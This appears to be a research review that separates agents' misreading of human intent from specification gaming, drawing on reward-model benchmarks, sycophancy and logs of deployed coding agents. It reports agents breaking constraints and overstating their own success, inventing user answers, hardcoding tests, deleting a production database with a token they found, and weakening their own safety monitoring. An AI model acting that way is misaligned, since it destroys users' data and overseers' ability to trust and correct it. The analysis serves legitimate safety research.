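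Training may still connect these violations to gaming. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training its own models, reports that reinforcement learning tends to weaken obedience to constraints in the system message (the developer's standing instructions) unless training also covers instruction-following. This resembles the neglect of unmeasured attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A model rewarded only for working code may learn a habit of ignoring other requirements and keep it on tasks where breaking a rule gains nothing. Observing only the finished model can't show whether a habit began this way.

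Rules about process are the hardest to check. A program can count the words in an answer, but *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the final text doesn't show whether an agent followed an instruction to read each file individually. To check such rules, Wen and colleagues gave their judging agent a record of the tested agent's actions.

### Missing facts and missing purposes

Suppose a developer tells an agent to restart "the slow server", and two servers fit that description. The agent is missing only a name, and once it has the name, it doesn't need to apply any convention or judgment. It's therefore unclear whether this counts as a lack of human context. If every missing name counts, human context density could measure little more than poor documentation.

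*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) separates two errors that seem to match this distinction. An agent may choose the right tool but give it a value that the available information doesn't support, such as the wrong payment amount. Or it may adopt one of several plausible interpretations, as when a user asks it to "handle" a payment request and it takes this to mean paying. The server example fits both descriptions, since the agent's guess is an unsupported value and also one reading of an ambiguous phrase.

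A more useful test is whether someone with full access to the machines, but not to the people or their messages, could find the answer. They could measure which server responds more slowly, so that is an operational fact. If both servers are equally slow, no measurement will reveal which one the developer meant. The missing fact should then count as human context, even though a single word would supply it.

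Even when the developer names the server, the purpose of the restart is unclear. The developer may want the service back as quickly as possible, or may be trying to find out why it keeps slowing down. In the second case, restarting immediately could destroy the evidence, so a careful colleague would save the logs first.

| What is missing | Example | Who or what can supply it | Human context? |
|---|---|---|---|
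| A fact about the system | Which server responds more slowly | The machines | No |
| What a phrase refers to | Which of two equally slow servers the developer means | The developer, in a word | Yes |
| A local rule | Never restart this server during office hours | The team or its written policy | Yes, unless the agent can read the policy |
| A purpose | Whether to restore the service quickly or investigate the fault | The developer, perhaps after some thought | Yes |

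By this test, the missing error messages in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study are mostly not human context, because an agent could often reproduce the crash itself. The vague targets in UnderSpecBench mostly are human context, because several objects fit the phrase and only the hidden record shows which one the user meant. UnderSpecBench is therefore evidence for the misreading half of the hypothesis, but mainly for phrases with an unclear reference. The evidence about purposes is much weaker. The closest is UnderSpecBench's intent axis, which had a smaller effect and varies how clearly the user states an action, not why the user wants it.

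The method makes purposes hard to study because it only works for tasks with a correct outcome that a program can recognise. UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench are both limited to such tasks. A request to make a speech more moving has no equivalent of the hidden list of branches. To include it, researchers would have to rely on people's judgments of the result, or on a model trained to predict those judgments.

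## Errors of reward models on objective and subjective tasks

Developers often use a reward model to score work that no program can check, such as a moving speech. The reward model errs when it scores the worse of two responses higher. If unstated human standards cause misreadings, reward models should err more on writing and conversation than on mathematics and code. Their raw accuracy partly fits this, but human disagreement and the difficulty of the comparisons could explain much of the difference in accuracy.

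Most reward models give each response a single number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two of these numbers into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. By the formula, the correct description had a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one.

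### Steady scores can still be wrong

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how far this probability falls when the wording changes in ways that should not affect which response is better. They tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench's pairs of responses about chat, mathematics, code and safety. They made five kinds of change to the prompts, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to the responses, such as substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them into another language.

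The reward models' confidence hardly fell on mathematics and code but fell much more on chat and safety. On the chat pairs, translation significantly reduced confidence for 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did so for 20. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones.

However, the chat pairs are not really subjective, because Liu and colleagues made the worse responses by inserting factual errors into the better ones. Human annotators then checked that the errors were there. The safety pairs, which test when a refusal is appropriate, depend more on a human standard.

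A steady score can also be wrong. If a reward model gives the right answer to a mathematics problem a 50% chance both before and after a change in wording, its confidence hasn't fallen, but it was only guessing to begin with. RM-Bench gives some reason to suspect that steady scores can hide poor accuracy. In its hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more attractive length or formatting, the leading reward model chose correctly only 28.4% of the time for mathematics and 30.7% for code, compared with 50% for guessing.

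### One reward model on three benchmarks

Three other studies tested the same open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so their standards can be compared with the model held constant. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to find the one good response among four. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, a website where people submit requests and compare two models' responses. It includes only the creative and everyday requests, which also supplied the prompts for its benchmark, DailyBench.

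Zhou and Li (2026) vary only style in *RMGAP*. They generate four responses to a request and then write four new requests, each suited to one of the responses. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

The last column of the table adjusts for guessing. It gives the model's improvement over guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement.

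| Task | What makes a response better | Accuracy | Guessing | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3% | 25% | 55% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | The answer is right | 77.6% | 25% | 70% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | It contains no factual errors | 84.6% | 25% | 79% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | It complies or refuses appropriately | 96.7% | 25% | 96% |
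| RewardBench 2, focus | It answers the question asked | 98.4% | 25% | 98% |
| Everyday preferences | One user voted for it | 68.7% | 50% | 37% |
| RMGAP, chat | It has the requested style | 71.0% | 50% | 42% |
| RMGAP, reasoning | It has the requested style | 63.8% | 50% | 28% |

The model was less accurate at predicting everyday preferences than on any RewardBench 2 task, as the hypothesis suggests. Within RewardBench 2, though, it did worst on instructions that a simple program can check. It did best on focus, where the wrong responses are off-topic and so easy to reject. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how subtle the errors are. It also depends on whether the judge could do the task itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics but 80.5% on focus.

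In RMGAP, the best reward model scored 73.1% on chat and 65.9% on reasoning. The lower reasoning score is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code responses were correct, so the reward model had to compare style in every domain. A mathematical topic therefore doesn't guarantee an objective comparison. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations leave less room for stylistic variation, which makes the differences harder to detect.

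Jia and colleagues tested seven reward models. Their scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2 and more narrowly, from 60.0% to 68.7%, on everyday preferences. Some of this narrowing comes from the different guessing rates. After the same adjustment as in the table, the ranges are roughly 45–79% and 20–37%. The three best models on RewardBench 2 were also the best on everyday preferences, but among the other four, better judgment of correctness brought no clear advantage. Two of those four differed by 12.8 points on RewardBench 2 but scored 62.1% and 62.3% on everyday preferences.

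### Judging creative writing

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove correctness from the comparison. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertising copy. They discarded texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear violations of the prompt, and kept only pairs in which at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text.

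Four standard reward models, which output only a number, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen general language models averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reached 81.8% on the English pairs.

Ying and colleagues present this as an advantage of reasoning, but 81.8% was the best single result. The three reward models that reason before judging averaged about 65% across both languages, and one of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. Reasoning didn't help the general language models either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which the study classes as a standard model, scored 68.7%. The best reward model's training may matter more than its reasoning.

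One of the four standard reward models scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50%, although the study also describes these models as indistinguishable from chance. The English results for two others are identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out both sets of results would raise the average only to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds.

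A second claim, that accuracy varies widely between genres, has less support. The most extreme figures include 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry, which match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11. With so few pairs, chance alone could produce large differences.

### How much human disagreement explains

A reward model can't match everyone when people disagree. Some users prefer detailed answers and others short ones. Jia and colleagues had two annotators review 50 of the everyday comparisons, and the annotators found both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases. The study cites earlier research in which people agreed on 70–80% of preferences, and Jia and colleagues treat this level of agreement as a limit on accuracy.

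A reward model's accuracy can, however, exceed the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer the same response. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always picks the popular response will match one person's vote 80% of the time and the majority vote of three people about 90% of the time.

More generally, if two people agree with probability a, the best possible accuracy at predicting one person's vote lies between

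a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

At 75% agreement, the limit is between 75% and 85%. The lower value applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper value applies if every pair is equally contested. The Skywork model's 68.7% is 18.7 points above guessing out of a possible 25 to 35, or about 53–75% of the possible improvement. Its results on precise instructions and mathematics were 55% and 70%. Human disagreement could therefore explain the whole difference between everyday preferences and these two objective tasks, although the comparison is approximate because the preference task offers two responses and the objective tasks offer four.

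Published ceilings need similar care. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, reports a ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as one rater's agreement with the majority of the other four. But its formula includes the rater's own vote in the majority. When five raters split three to two, the formula gives 60%, whereas comparing each rater only with the other four, and counting a tie as half, gives 30%.

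Experts disagree more in some fields than in others. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. A model scored against their choices would therefore tend to look less accurate on the arts even if it judged every field equally well.

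Disagreement among people doesn't explain every error. *UrbanAlign* (2026) compares a model's judgments of street photographs with those of two randomly formed groups of people. The groups agreed 81.6% of the time on which street looked safer, and the model scored 81.8%. The groups agreed 86.7% of the time on which street looked more depressing, but the model scored only 68.5%. People evidently shared a standard for "depressing" that the model didn't capture.

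*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 pairs rated by both crowdworkers and experts. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six models in the same order. Because a reward model learns from individual pairs, it could learn different standards from two groups that produce the same ranking.

### Stating the standard

If missing context causes some of these errors, telling the judge which standard to use should help. Jia and colleagues added criteria such as a preference for concise answers. With these criteria, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, rose from 59.5% to 86.2% on topics held out for testing. Training the same model on the preferences without the criteria raised its accuracy only to 64.6%.

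These gains are probably larger than a real user would see. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, so a criterion could describe the feature that separated them. A user who writes criteria before seeing the responses can't target that feature. RMGAP also shows that a stated preference isn't always enough for a reward model to choose correctly. Its requests indicate the style the user wants, but the best reward model chose the right response in only 70% of pairs.

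Given a clear reference, an AI judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators scored 168 images against a written explanation of what each should show. Corrected for chance, their agreement with one another averaged 0.53, and an AI judge's agreement with each of them ranged from 0.53 to 0.58.

### When the judge can't see the result

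A judge can also fail because it lacks evidence, even when everyone agrees on the standard. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. People labelled 1,019 runs as successes or failures, and 27 models that read text and images then judged the same runs.

Across all the judges, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 difficult runs. A judge that failed every one of those runs would have scored about the same, since 70% of them were failures.

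Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with the human-written checking programs of OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks. False passes made up 88% of the judges' errors. Successful runs outnumbered failed ones, so an excess of failed runs can't explain the imbalance. The false passes were concentrated in long runs and in applications where success is hard to verify. Beyond 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false-pass rate rose from 20% to 37%. The checking programs also make errors, so some of these disagreements may not be judge errors.

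The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. They normally saw the last five screenshots along with the agent's recorded thoughts and actions. Removing the thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while choosing different screenshots changed 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. A false claim of success at the end of a run could therefore mislead the judges.

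These errors have little to do with unstated standards, because whether an email was sent is a matter of fact. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make a similar distinction for human supervisors. They list context-sensitive judgment and contested values separately from limited attention and work that supervisors lack the expertise to verify.

In OSReward, people also rated 440 successful runs for efficiency, meaning few wasted steps, and for alignment, meaning no side effects beyond what the user asked for. A judge that always gave the same rating would score 50% on either measure. Among the seven strong judges compared, the highest scores were 71.4% for efficiency and 58.7% for alignment, and all seven scored lower on alignment than on efficiency. They tended to give the top alignment rating whatever the agent had done.

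This comparison is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparisons between fields because it uses the same runs and judges. Alignment depends more on what the user would accept. But people rated both qualities, and side effects may just be harder to find in the record than wasted steps.

### How a judge's mistakes become rewards

A reward model's errors matter more when developers use it to train another model, called the policy. If the reward model scores a confident claim of success as if it were actual success, the policy can earn rewards just by making the claim. Misread intent in the reward model then leads to specification gaming by the policy.

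False passes are especially dangerous on hard tasks. As a judge in OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successful runs and 11.1% of failed ones. At these rates, if an agent succeeds half the time, 11% of the runs the judge accepts are failures. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, 52% are failures, so a policy trained on those verdicts would receive more than half its rewards for failed work, even though the judge is right about 89% of the time.

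Searching for high scores makes rare errors more common. Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs contain a flaw that earns the highest possible score. If a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that output has a 63% chance of containing the flaw. Training can have the same effect by making such outputs more frequent. *Overoptimization* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality that people wanted falls.

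Benchmark accuracy only partly predicts how well a reward model will perform in training. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with success at choosing the best of several outputs. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, so the highest-scoring reward model wasn't always the best choice.

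Zang and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models, five stable and five unstable. For each reward model, they trained one policy on clean data and another on data altered with changes such as typing errors and unusual formatting. The more easily a reward model lost confidence, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. All the tasks were general conversation, and GPT-5 judged the results. The experiment doesn't show that the policies learned to exploit particular errors in the reward models.

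### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. It can arise even if the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with it over a correct reply 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply gets ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 more reward, so a policy that only maximises reward will agree every time.

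Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving far from the original model, which reduces the effect. Under the best policy, the odds of agreeing are then the original odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model agreed half the time and β is 0.1, a modest preference among raters makes the trained model agree about 98% of the time. Predicting the raters' votes more accurately would not prevent this.

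In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings measured whether users liked an answer at the time, even if it served them badly.

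Sycophancy is a form of specification gaming, but it often appears on requests with high human context density, such as advice about a personal decision. Such requests have no clean objective, but a reward model still gives the responses a numerical score. The hypothesis would therefore predict mostly misreadings on these tasks, even though training also rewards gaming.

### One method for sycophancy and test-gaming

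*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that reduces both sycophancy and the gaming of test suites. The model first answers a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, such as an instruction not to flatter. Developers then train it as though the prompt had permitted the behaviour, without changing the scoring rule.

Using a training prompt that permits flattery changes what the model learns from a mistaken reward. If a flattering answer earns a high score, training links the flattery to a prompt that allowed it, so the model has less reason to flatter without permission. If an honest answer earns the high score, the model learns to be honest even when the prompt permits flattery.

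The study reports that the method kept models from becoming sycophantic, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates their code, and pursuing evaluation criteria at the expense of good chat responses. The method therefore worked with both test scores and scores for conversation quality.

This suggests that the behaviours share one cause, a training signal that rewards something the developers did not want. It is weaker evidence for a shared cause inside the model, such as a general tendency to pursue high scores. Recontextualization acts on the link between a prompt and a rewarded behaviour, so it could work on several unrelated behaviours. A more direct test would apply the method only to sycophancy and measure whether the same model also games fewer coding tests. If it did, a tendency learned from human approval might carry over to tasks with a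 clear objective, and the kind of task would predict gaming less well.

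## What logs and incidents from deployed agents show

Logs of deployed agents contain people's real requests, whereas experimenters write their own tasks, often with a deliberate loophole or gap. Researchers could therefore use logs to compare how often misreading and gaming occur in ordinary work. But logs seldom record what the person wanted, so researchers have to infer it from the person's reaction, and people react only to failures they notice.

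### Finding failures in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied developer sessions from two public collections. SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. An early release of the SWE-chat dataset supplied 5,785 more, from January to April 2026. In about 12,200 sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor, where developers tend to supervise it closely. In the other 8,400 or so, it worked from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger jobs.

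The researchers counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each full session and proposed 29,896 episodes, each with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118. More than a third of the rejected episodes involved work that an agent had supposedly skipped but might have done outside the visible log. Another fifth involved alleged misreadings of the developer's intention to which the developer never objected.

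Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also checked 30 whole sessions for missed episodes and scored the coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the process on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, while GPT-5.4 had found 340. The count of visible failures therefore looks fairly reliable.

The labels are less certain. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed label for the kind of failure 84% of the time and for the cause 72%. The experts had initially agreed on the cause in 65% of episodes.

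| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
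| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. Software has more automatic tests than most fields, yet over a quarter of these episodes involve a misreading. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because many of the requests had no test attached. For example, the agent could not have learned from a test what kind of pagination the developer had in mind.

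### Vague requests and overreach

Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10% of the misreadings to underspecified instructions. This is limited evidence that missing context causes misreadings, because the figure partly reflects how similarly the two labels are defined. Both apply when the request left room for interpretation and the agent filled it incorrectly, and the cause label adds only that the room must be meaningful. The study also doesn't measure how vague the successful requests were, so it can't show how much vagueness raises the risk of a misreading. UnderSpecBench is much better evidence of that because it varied the instruction and kept the task fixed.

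Misreading and overreach occurred in the same session 1.39 times as often as they would if they were independent, a ratio called *lift*. For example, if 20% of sessions contained a misreading and 10% contained overreach, both would occur in 2% of sessions by chance, but in 2.8% with a lift of 1.39.

Some of this association comes from single events that receive both labels. In one case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slide to portrait, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The agent had both misread the question and made a change nobody requested. Among overreach episodes, 39.29% also count as misreadings, compared with 26.95% of all episodes. Projects with vague requests may therefore need protection against unwanted changes as well as wrong interpretations.

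### Supervised and delegated work

Constraint violations made up almost half of the episodes on the command line and about a third in editors. Faulty code made up a larger share in editors than on the command line. Both differences were smaller but still present when Tang and colleagues compared the two settings using only the SpecStory data.

These shares can mislead readers about risk, because constraint violations made up more of the failures in delegated command-line work but were less frequent per message. Editor sessions had about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages, and command-line sessions had about 5. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 4.3 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. The per-message comparison is also imperfect, since one command-line message can start much more work.

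Delegation may change the mix of failures. A developer who plans to leave an agent alone has a reason to state more rules in advance, which leaves the agent less to misread but more rules to break. Underspecified instructions were indeed a less common cause on the command line (11.15%) than in editors (17.65%). Developers may also miss small coding errors that would be obvious in an editor. But the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the log isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

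The damage also spread further in delegated work. Among the episodes that damaged a system, the harm reached beyond the code to external services in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases. In over 90% of all episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust, and only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Failures tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of containing another, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Each kind of failure was also more likely than usual after a failure of the same kind. Something about a project could predict the kind of failure, but an unsolved bug or a demanding developer present in both sessions could produce the same pattern.

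### Trends over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell steadily. The fitted drop over the whole period was about 12 episodes per 100 messages. Two likely reasons are that agents improved and that command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, became more common.

Within this shrinking total, the shares of constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports rose, while those of faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and apparent completion, while obedience to a developer's rules and honest reporting are harder to measure. If so, the trend matches the theory that optimisation fails to improve whatever the reward leaves out. However, because the total fell, the larger share of constraint violations doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke more rules.

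Only the rise in constraint violations was statistically significant in both editor and command-line sessions. The rise in inaccurate self-reports was not significant in either setting. Misreadings fell as a share of all episodes but showed no significant trend within either setting, so the growth of command-line work probably explains the decline. The logs are therefore not good evidence that better models are making misreadings a smaller part of the problem.

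### Why the labels do not separate misreading from gaming

The study has no label for specification gaming. If an agent hardcoded the answers to a test and the developer complained, the episode could count as faulty code, a broken constraint or an inaccurate report, depending on the complaint. If the developer never noticed, the episode wouldn't appear in the data.

Inaccurate self-reports are the most likely place to find gaming, but they also include honest mistakes. One developer asked an agent to verify that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because a database column was missing. The agent may have overlooked the column, or it may have claimed success without checking because such claims had earned approval in training. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause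 of 48.17% of the inaccurate reports and 26.85% of all episodes.

Transluce, a research organisation, used a stricter standard in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. A language model judged 8,600 sessions, from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, by comparing agents' claims with the commands they ran and the output they received. The study counted an agent as overselling its success if it claimed more than this evidence supported and could easily have reported accurately. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. The study also found that agents weakened reviews of their own work without permission in a similar share of sessions.

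Transluce's definition of a severe case excludes mistakes that the agent seemed to believe, so it is closer to gaming than the broader label is. But it includes claims with no basis, even when nothing shows that the agent knew they were false. In one session, an agent had to interview the user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a specific choice for each question and saved them all as the user's decisions. It had no answers to misread, and there is no known score that inventing them would raise. The failure is serious whether the agent was confused or had learned to produce records that looked complete.

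Episodes labeled as constraint violations are just as mixed. In one, an agent helping to set up passwordless login changed a cloud service in a way that destroyed user accounts. According to the study, the agent should have inferred that it needed to protect the accounts once the loss became visible. The developer had not stated this requirement before complaining, so the first loss was a misreading or a technical mistake. Only later, when the agent made changes that threatened to delete the accounts again, did it ignore something the developer had made clear.

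Forgetting may explain other violations. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of episodes to lost context, but they attribute 36.49% to a failure to follow instructions, with no more specific explanation. In some of those episodes, the agent could have forgotten a rule without leaving a trace in the log.

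### What complaints fail to capture

The amount of pushback depends heavily on how pushback is defined. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later release of its dataset, with almost 18,000 sessions. In sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3%.

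That is about nine times the rate Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, which was 5 episodes per 100 messages, even though most of those sessions came from an earlier version of the same dataset. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection or report of a failure, while Tang and colleagues combined related complaints into one episode and discarded episodes with too little evidence. A session with pushback can also still succeed. A language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success, and many corrections are part of working towards an acceptable result.

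A narrower definition of pushback can leave out the most relevant cases. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, does not count a message as pushback if it only adds information that the agent couldn't have had. This is fair to the agent, but it excludes messages such as "I meant the branch from last spring", which researchers studying human context need to find. They should record separately whether the agent was wrong and whether it could have known better.

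Another possible measure is how much of the agents' code developers keep. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of it survived into the developers' saved changes, and that developers deleted most of the rest. In an earlier release, with about 6,000 sessions, the figure was 44%. Discarded code may be wrong, unwanted or one of several experiments, so deletion doesn't identify the kind of failure.

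Surviving code isn't necessarily good either. When the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when the developer and the agent both wrote some. Yet the code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that developers may have kept more of it because they examined it less. Less scrutiny would also make code that games its tests more likely to survive.

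Complaints are therefore likely to undercount gaming more than misreading. A developer usually sees at once that an agent has built infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages, but a hardcoded answer passes the test the developer would use to find it. Suppose 100 misreadings and 100 cases of gaming occur, and developers notice 80 of the misreadings and 20 of the gaming cases. Misreadings would then make up 80% of the noticed failures but only half of all failures. These detection rates are invented, since no study of these logs has measured the true ones.

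Even users' visible reactions can be misleading. Transluce found sessions that ended early, users who retracted complaints, and users who seemed to accept a shortcut by continuing to work. To correct for this, researchers could ask developers to review a random sample of finished work, including work they had accepted without comment.

### Two incidents that are hard to classify

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page identifies it as a Cursor agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, wrote about the deletion in a widely shared post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

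The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and, without asking for help, used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Crane saying that the agent decided to do this "entirely on its own initiative". The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume.

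Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. In Crane's post, the reply is a written confession that lists the safety rules the agent broke. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* adds that the agent admitted to guessing, acting without permission and not understanding the command. Railway later recovered the data.

| Possible label | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
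|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | The agent listed rules that it had broken | It made the list only after Crane asked for an explanation |
| Capability failure | It said that it hadn't understood the command | This also comes from the later explanation |
| Misreading intent | It may have assumed that Crane would accept a deletion to fix the problem | The task was routine, and nobody had asked for a deletion |
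| Specification gaming | The deletion was an attempt to remove an obstacle to finishing the task | No known test or score would have rewarded it |

Constraint violation is the best-supported label because it doesn't depend on the agent's motive. A capability failure probably occurred too, if the agent didn't know what the command would delete. The agent's confession is weak evidence of what it understood or why it acted. To test either, researchers would need to rerun the agent from just before the deletion with the oversight or the instructions changed.

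A density score would probably not have predicted this incident, because the contents of the volume were a matter of operational fact, not human context. Asking for permission would still have prevented the damage. As in UnderSpecBench, the size of the possible loss apparently did not make the agent cautious enough.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that it has no "satisfying explanation" of the cause. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hasn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. If they were overzealous, they misread what the instructions allowed. A tendency to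 evade monitoring would count as gaming only if escaping it helped the agents score well on something. OpenAI can examine its agents far more closely than outsiders can, so its uncertainty is a reason not to confidently label incidents known only from news reports.

### Logs from outside software

Little comparable evidence exists for agents that do other kinds of work, such as planning events or handling customers' requests. The closest large source is ordinary chat. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. Claude found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and 12% were clearly visible.

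The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible sign fell to 50%, so counting complaints would still miss about half of them.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures became much less common, but most of the remaining ones were still invisible. The second result is weak evidence of whether people would notice these failures, because no user saw the new answers.

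One of the study's eight categories, the "silent mismatch", closely resembles misread intent. In a silent mismatch, the answer addresses a different goal from the user's but seems plausible enough that nobody points out the difference. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, describes a related failure in which a system responds to "its own interpretation rather than the user's intent". None of the categories identifies gaming, so these logs can't show the relative frequency of the two failures either.

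Claude assigned the final labels from short reports, without reading the conversations themselves. The reports listed signals, such as a user's frustration or an ignored correction, that three language models had found in the conversations. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels when they worked from these reports, but less often when they read the full conversations. The high agreement may therefore mean only that both models interpreted the same reports in the same way.

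In OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to search more recent ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The language models sometimes identified problems that the users didn't seem to have noticed.

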